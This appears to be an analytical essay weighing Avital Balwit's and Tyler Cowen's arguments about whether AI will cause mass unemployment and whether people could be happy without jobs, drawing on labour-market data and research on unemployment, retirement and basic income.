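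Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Preview (August)* (2026) notes that payrolls grew by an average of 75,000 a month over the same period, or about 450,000 in all. The count of cuts leaves out companies that replace people without saying so or stop hiring. It may also include companies that would have cut the jobs anyway and blamed AI because that looked better than admitting to weak sales.

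National totals can hide a decline in a small group, and there is good evidence of one among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology companies, which suggests that it wasn't simply the result of those companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then stopping. Most of the affected workers are under 25, so the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54 would miss most of the decline.

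Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked the answers to official records, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two results are compatible, since an average over all workers can stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners. The Danish data also end in 2024, when AI agents could do very little on their own.

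Remote job postings rose 33% in the third quarter of 2026, the third quarterly rise in a row, according to Scripps News' *Remote jobs are booming again. Here's where the openings are* (2026). So far, this counts against Balwit's view that remote work will go first, though most of the openings favour experienced workers, which fits the American study. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That is encouraging for freelancers who can get those projects, but it doesn't show whether other freelancers' old work is coming back.

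### Cowen's case against mass unemployment

Tyler Cowen, who wrote the Free Press essay with Balwit, agrees that AI will become very powerful but thinks people will be slow to use it. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen said that some people he knows at Anthropic expect society to rebuild its institutions around AI within a year or two, and called this "very, very, very wrong". He didn't name them, and he said it wasn't the company's official position. He compared AI to electricity, which took the United States 40 years to distribute properly. He expects AI to take less time, but much more than two years.

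Cowen says in Lichtenberg (2026), *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits make up roughly 40–50% of the American economy and will be very slow to adjust. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from roughly 2% to 2.5%. After 20 years, that would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but not one that implies the end of work.

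Cowen also expects there to be plenty of work left, such as gathering data for AI systems, taking part in experiments on new drugs, and helping other countries adopt AI on their own terms. He thinks total leisure will rise, but that many people will first work harder to avoid falling behind. He is much gloomier about the professional elite. He imagines two-thirds of London's rule-following lawyers, bankers and consultants being "toast" over 20 to 25 years, though he expects them to find other, lower-paid work.

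Part of his argument is comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can make sense to employ people even when a machine is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 contracts or 10 lesson plans, and a person can produce one of either in an hour. In the time the machine takes to write a lesson plan, it could have written 10 contracts, while the person could have written only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the lesson plans to the person.

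But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have something useful to do, not that they can live on the pay. Nobody will pay the person more for a lesson plan than it costs to have the machine write one, which is the price of six minutes of computing. If an hour of computing costs $200, the person can earn at most $20 an hour, and if it costs $2, at most 20 cents. AI is getting cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models cost less than the previous versions and run up to 30% faster. The new jobs Cowen describes will pay well only if they need something machines can't supply cheaply, and he says little about why machines couldn't gather data cheaply once robots are good.

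### What would settle it

Balwit has a decent reply to Cowen on speed. An AI system that can do a manager's job can also help reorganise the office, whereas electricity couldn't rewire a factory. She makes a version of this argument at the end of her essay, saying that systems able to replace people should also be able to help with the problems they cause. New companies also don't need to wait for old ones to adapt. Cowen himself doubts that anyone can keep a more productive technology out of the market for long, and he thinks one person with AI agents can probably already do the work of a think tank.

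Her reply is weaker for hospitals and government offices, where the law often requires a person and competitors can't easily enter. Balwit already expects those to change slowly, so the dispute is about the other half of the economy. Low unemployment in 2026 doesn't settle it, because either of them could be right even if AI hasn't replaced most workers by now.

The first evidence of whether Balwit or Cowen is right should come from software companies, freelance markets and customer service centres, because few rules stop them from using AI. If Balwit is right, the hiring slump among young workers will spread to experienced ones, and those who lose their jobs won't find similar work elsewhere. If Cowen is right, these businesses will keep hiring, but for different tasks, even as AI scores on the Remote Labor Index approach 100%.

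Pay would be better evidence than hours, because Balwit and Cowen both expect people to work less eventually. In Cowen's future, people can afford more time off, so hours fall while wages hold up. If machines are replacing workers, wages in exposed occupations should fall along with hours. The share of business income that goes to workers should fall too. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, tracks that share back to 1947. Only a large and lasting fall would be persuasive, because the American labour share was already declining in the 2000s, long before language models could replace workers.

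## Could people live well without jobs?

Balwit asks only whether people could be as happy without work as they are now, assuming that a universal basic income or some other transfer meets everyone's material needs. She admits that this assumption "may feel like cheating". She also acknowledges that her question leaves a lot out, since work has been the best way to spread wealth, and it also gives people company, status and meaning, and helps keep politics stable.

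Balwit accepts that people who lose their jobs tend to become sadder, sicker and more anxious. But they usually lose their income too, and many feel ashamed of being idle while everyone around them works. A basic income would replace the money, and if nearly everybody stopped working, nobody would stand out for not having a job. People would still have a lot of time to fill, but she thinks they could be happy if they filled it well.

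Balwit's argument depends on how much of the harm of unemployment comes from lost income and shame. If most of it comes from losing the work itself, even a generous basic income won't fix it.

### When nobody is to blame

Balwit looks at the collapse of Spain's construction industry for evidence of how unemployment affects health. Illness can also cause people to lose their jobs, which makes simple comparisons of people with and without jobs unreliable, but the collapse put healthy and unhealthy builders alike out of work. *Feeling Useless* (2018), by Lídia Farré, Francesco Fasani and Hannes Mueller, used health surveys from before and after the crash. By Balwit's account, unemployment made people about 15% more likely to report poor health and about a third more likely to report a mental disorder.

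The harm was greater than those percentages suggest. Farré and her co-authors estimated that a ten-point rise in the unemployment rate raised the rates of poor health and mental disorders by three percentage points each across the affected population, including people who kept their jobs. If all the extra cases were among people who lost their jobs, that is about three more cases of each for every ten jobs lost.

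The Spanish study is good evidence that unemployment causes harm, but it fits poorly with the rest of Balwit's argument. The builders lost their jobs alongside their workmates, in a crash that was obviously not their fault, and many suffered anyway. The researchers attributed this to long unemployment, little hope of finding work, and a feeling of uselessness. The builders had also lost income, so the study can't show how they would have felt on a basic income.

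Balwit's happier example comes from Canada in 2020. In *A Forced Vacation?*, Scott Schieman, Quan Mai and Ryu Won Kang surveyed workers during the first months of the pandemic and interviewed some who had been temporarily laid off. In April, the laid-off workers were less distressed than people still working, but by May the two groups were about equally distressed. Many of the interviewees enjoyed the rest and the time with their families, and they didn't blame themselves, because so many others were in the same position. Government payments, savings and lower spending kept most of them from worrying too much about money.

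Stress among people out of work rose later in the pandemic. Balwit suggests that long unemployment may feel different from short unemployment, or that people may have been running out of savings. A basic income would help only with the savings problem. Comparing the unemployed with people still working in April 2020 also makes unemployment look better than it usually is, because those workers had to worry about catching a new virus at work or do their jobs from a kitchen table, while people on temporary layoff had jobs to go back to.

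If shame matters, losing a job should hurt less when the whole plant closes than when the boss picks a few people to lay off. Jennie Brand, Becca Levy and William Gallo tested this on several hundred older American workers in *Effects of Layoffs and Plant Closings on Depression Among Older Workers* (2008). Depression rose among men and women after both kinds of job loss. The rise was larger after layoffs for men, as the shame theory predicts, but larger after closures for women. Balwit says the researchers had no great explanation for the women's results. She still concludes from this study and the Canadian one that people might be happier if automation took nearly everyone's job, though only the men's results support this.

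A paper she doesn't cite offers better evidence for her view. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans as they reached retirement. Those who had been unemployed became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. People who retired from a job were, on average, as satisfied as before. The obvious explanation is that retired people aren't expected to work.

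But shared unemployment can also be miserable. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, about three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people did less even though they had much more free time. They even borrowed fewer library books. The villagers were desperately poor, which a basic income would prevent. Still, having neighbours in the same position was clearly not enough to keep them active.

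### How much free time is too much?

In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021), Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield used two surveys covering 35,375 Americans to study whether people can have too much free time. Wellbeing rose with free time, levelled off, and then fell. In the survey that recorded how people spent their day, it stopped rising at about two hours of free time a day and began to fall after about five.

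The researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined having a set amount of free time every day for at least six months. Seven hours a day sounded worse to them than three and a half, partly because they expected to feel unproductive. The difference shrank when they imagined spending the time productively. Balwit reports that participants saw no upper limit on social or productive free time, only on time spent alone or unproductively. She concludes that what people do with their time matters more than how much they have.

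That may be right, but Balwit's optimism relies on the imagination exercise, which she considers weaker evidence than the survey data. Someone with two free hours a day who gives up an eight-hour job would have ten, twice the amount at which wellbeing began to fall. They would also need to feel productive in a world where machines produce nearly everything. Friends and exercise seem like more dependable sources of wellbeing than feeling productive.

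Working hours have been falling for 150 years, and people are generally glad of it. Balwit rightly asks those who think a 40-hour week is natural why the benefits should stop there. Perhaps they don't, but cutting the week to zero would leave people without a job, which cutting it from 60 hours to 40 did not. If wellbeing rises and then falls as free time grows, a life without a job could be bad even though the labour movement was right to fight for the weekend.

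Retirement is the closest most people come to living without a job, and the studies Balwit cites have mixed findings on its effects. Men in urban China were happier after retiring, and English men reported better mental and physical health. A study that followed about 15,000 French workers from seven years before retirement to seven years after found much less fatigue and fewer depressive symptoms after retirement, but no change in the risk of major chronic disease.

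Dhaval Dave, Inas Rashad and Jasmina Spasojevic found the opposite among Americans between 1992 and 2005. According to Balwit's summary, retirement increased difficulty moving around and doing daily activities by 5–16% and illness by 5–6%, and worsened mental health by 6–9%. Retirees were less active and saw fewer people. Those who were married, kept exercising or worked part-time did better.

All these people were retirees who had worked for decades, earned pensions, and reached an age at which stopping work is respectable. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job has none of that. Balwit also points out that people between 60 and 75 tend to report being happier than younger adults, but the two groups differ in many ways besides retirement.

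Balwit's evidence from women's employment is even weaker. The share of American women in the formal labour force rose from 18% in 1890 to 57% in 2016, and women's reported happiness fell between the 1970s and the 2000s. Many other things changed in those decades, and she concedes that leaving work might not make women happier.

Balwit also mentions aristocrats, who filled their days with balls, hunting, letters and philosophy and seem to have been fine. She wonders whether people who trust the rich but not the poor with leisure are being snobbish. Some probably are, but part of the pleasure of being an aristocrat was ranking above everyone else, and a basic income can't give everyone that.

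The Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels, has no aristocrats, and its citizens can have nearly anything they want. They still have an urge not to feel useless, so they study and meddle with less advanced societies. Balwit asks what they will do when no such societies are left. She also asks whether people would bother to go to the stars if machines could do it better.

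### Reasons to do things badly

Balwit answers that people already do many things that others do better. She dances ballet for joy, knowing she will never be a prima ballerina. She counsels her friends, though a trained therapist might do it better, because it matters to them that she does it. She writes partly because she enjoys it and partly because she thinks it makes her a better person. An AI researcher told her he was practising for life after AGI by taking up jiu-jitsu and surfing, neither of which he was particularly good at.

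Chess supports her case, since people still play, watch and care who wins even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. But most of them play in their spare time and get their living, and often much of their self-respect, from something else. The same is true of the AI researcher who surfs. A hobby that is delightful alongside a career may be a poor replacement for one. Helping a friend is different, because the friend wants your help even if a better adviser is available. This is the strongest of her three reasons, since it gives people a way to be needed.

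For anyone who still feels lost, Balwit hopes that AI will help. If unemployment is one of humanity's main worries after AGI, then people must have built AI systems that broadly share their goals. Those systems would keep improving, so if intelligence can find a solution to a loss of purpose, they should be able to help find it. She grants that this may sound self-serving or wishful.

Intelligence may not be enough to find meaning. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) describes a city full of very clever people who don't know what makes a life well lived. She has been looking for meaning herself in churches and synagogues. A much cleverer AI system might do better, but good advice can't solve the problem of someone who is unhappy because nobody needs them. If the system told them to volunteer at a hospital, they still wouldn't be needed there, because it could do the work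 better.

### Work compared with money

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested the value of work more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. For about two months, one group did simple paid work, one received the same money without working, and the third served as a control. Paid work improved mental wellbeing substantially more than money alone did. Of those with jobs, 66% were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

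This is a problem for Balwit's argument. Bangladesh severely restricts refugees' right to work, so being jobless in the camps was normal. The cash group therefore had what she proposes on a small scale, an income without much shame, but still missed something the workers got. But two months in a refugee camp is very different from permanent leisure in a rich country, because refugees have lost their homes as well as their jobs and have far fewer ways to fill a day.

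The experiment also gives her some hope. The researchers had created the job themselves, so people can apparently benefit from work the economy doesn't need. A society that didn't need workers could still organise activities for people, with regular hours and someone expecting them to turn up. That would be closer to a public jobs programme than to giving people money and leaving them to fill their own time.

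Trials of basic income show what the money does by itself. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the people on $1,000 worked one to two hours less a week, and that their leisure time rose more than their time on any other activity. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but that the improvement was gone by the second.

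A smaller German trial was more encouraging. It paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. They worked about as much as before and reported better mental health and more satisfaction with their lives.

The American result is a reason not to assume that money makes people lastingly happier, but the German one suggests that it sometimes does. Neither tests Balwit's scenario, because most participants kept working. The payments were too small and temporary for most people to give up a career. Ethics boards would be unlikely to approve a real test, which would have to give people enough to live on permanently and prevent them from getting jobs.

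### Who would keep paying?

Luke Drago, who writes about the politics of AI, objects to an assumption in Balwit's argument. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AGI to oil. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them. That reason is much weaker when the money comes from oil, and many oil states treat their people badly. If AI did all the work, governments and companies everywhere would be in the same position as an oil state. Workers could no longer strike, and nobody would lose much money by neglecting them.

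A basic income would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Balwit sets this problem aside by assuming that transfers will meet people's needs, though she acknowledges that no government has adopted a policy for this. It is reasonable for an essay about happiness to take one question at a time, but this question is hard to separate from happiness. People who know that somebody else could cut off their income, and that they couldn't resist, have good reason to be anxious even while the money arrives.

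Drago and Laine don't show that this must happen. Norway grew rich on oil and still looks after its citizens, though it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners vote, but pensioners also live among workers who expect to need pensions themselves. If the objection is right, people would need to secure a basic income while they can still bargain with their labour. According to *Lessons from Avital Balwit*, an unofficial summary of her essays, she later argued for transfers that preserve people's dignity as well as their economic security. It is hard to preserve dignity with a payment that somebody can withdraw at will.

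### Feeling obsolete while still employed

A year after the Palladium essay, Balwit and Cowen published *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* in The Free Press. Rainie (2025), in *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human*, quotes the essay's questions, including "What exactly is special about our minds?" Weiss, the outlet's editor, introduced the essay as being about the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced and how to survive it.

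Balwit's own crisis concerns writing. "I was Claude pre-Claude," she writes in the passage that Marginal Revolution reproduces. She used to take pride in producing 2,000 good words an hour. In 2024 she called fast writing "arguably obsolete" and compared it to cutting blocks of ice from a frozen pond. By 2025 she had dropped the "arguably". She still thought she wrote better than the models, but they were far faster, and she expected them to overtake her in quality too. Using Claude at work impressed her, and it humbled her to see how easily it did what had made her feel uniquely valuable.

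The 2024 essay has no remedy for the loss Balwit felt while she still had her job. A basic income wouldn't have helped, because she hadn't lost her salary, and she had no shame of unemployment to overcome, because she had kept her standing among her colleagues. People who have built their identity on being clever may feel the same loss years before they lose any work, or without ever losing their jobs.

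Cowen, who was 63 and had a tenured university post, didn't fear for his own future, but he told readers that he asked himself every day how to stay relevant. He thought too few people did the same, and he called dismissing AI because it makes things up "the fool's trap of 2025". Trying to stay relevant is sensible advice for people who still can. If Balwit is right about where AI is going, the advice will eventually stop working, and people will need another basis for self-respect, such as the kindness, courage and humour that her career advice recommends.

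People may make that change fairly readily. Rainie describes research by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who found that after reading about advances in AI, people saw distinctively human attributes, such as humour, morality, love and relationships, as more essential to human nature. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because saying so after reading an article is much easier than rebuilding pride that came from a career.

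Relationships are not completely safe from AI either. In 2024 Balwit had cited them as a reason to do things that others do better. A year later, in the passage on Marginal Revolution, she says she sometimes takes tough questions to the model instead of her partner, and finds this eerie. According to *Lessons from Avital Balwit*, her mother found Claude's advice about retirement moving but still wanted to talk it over with her daughter.
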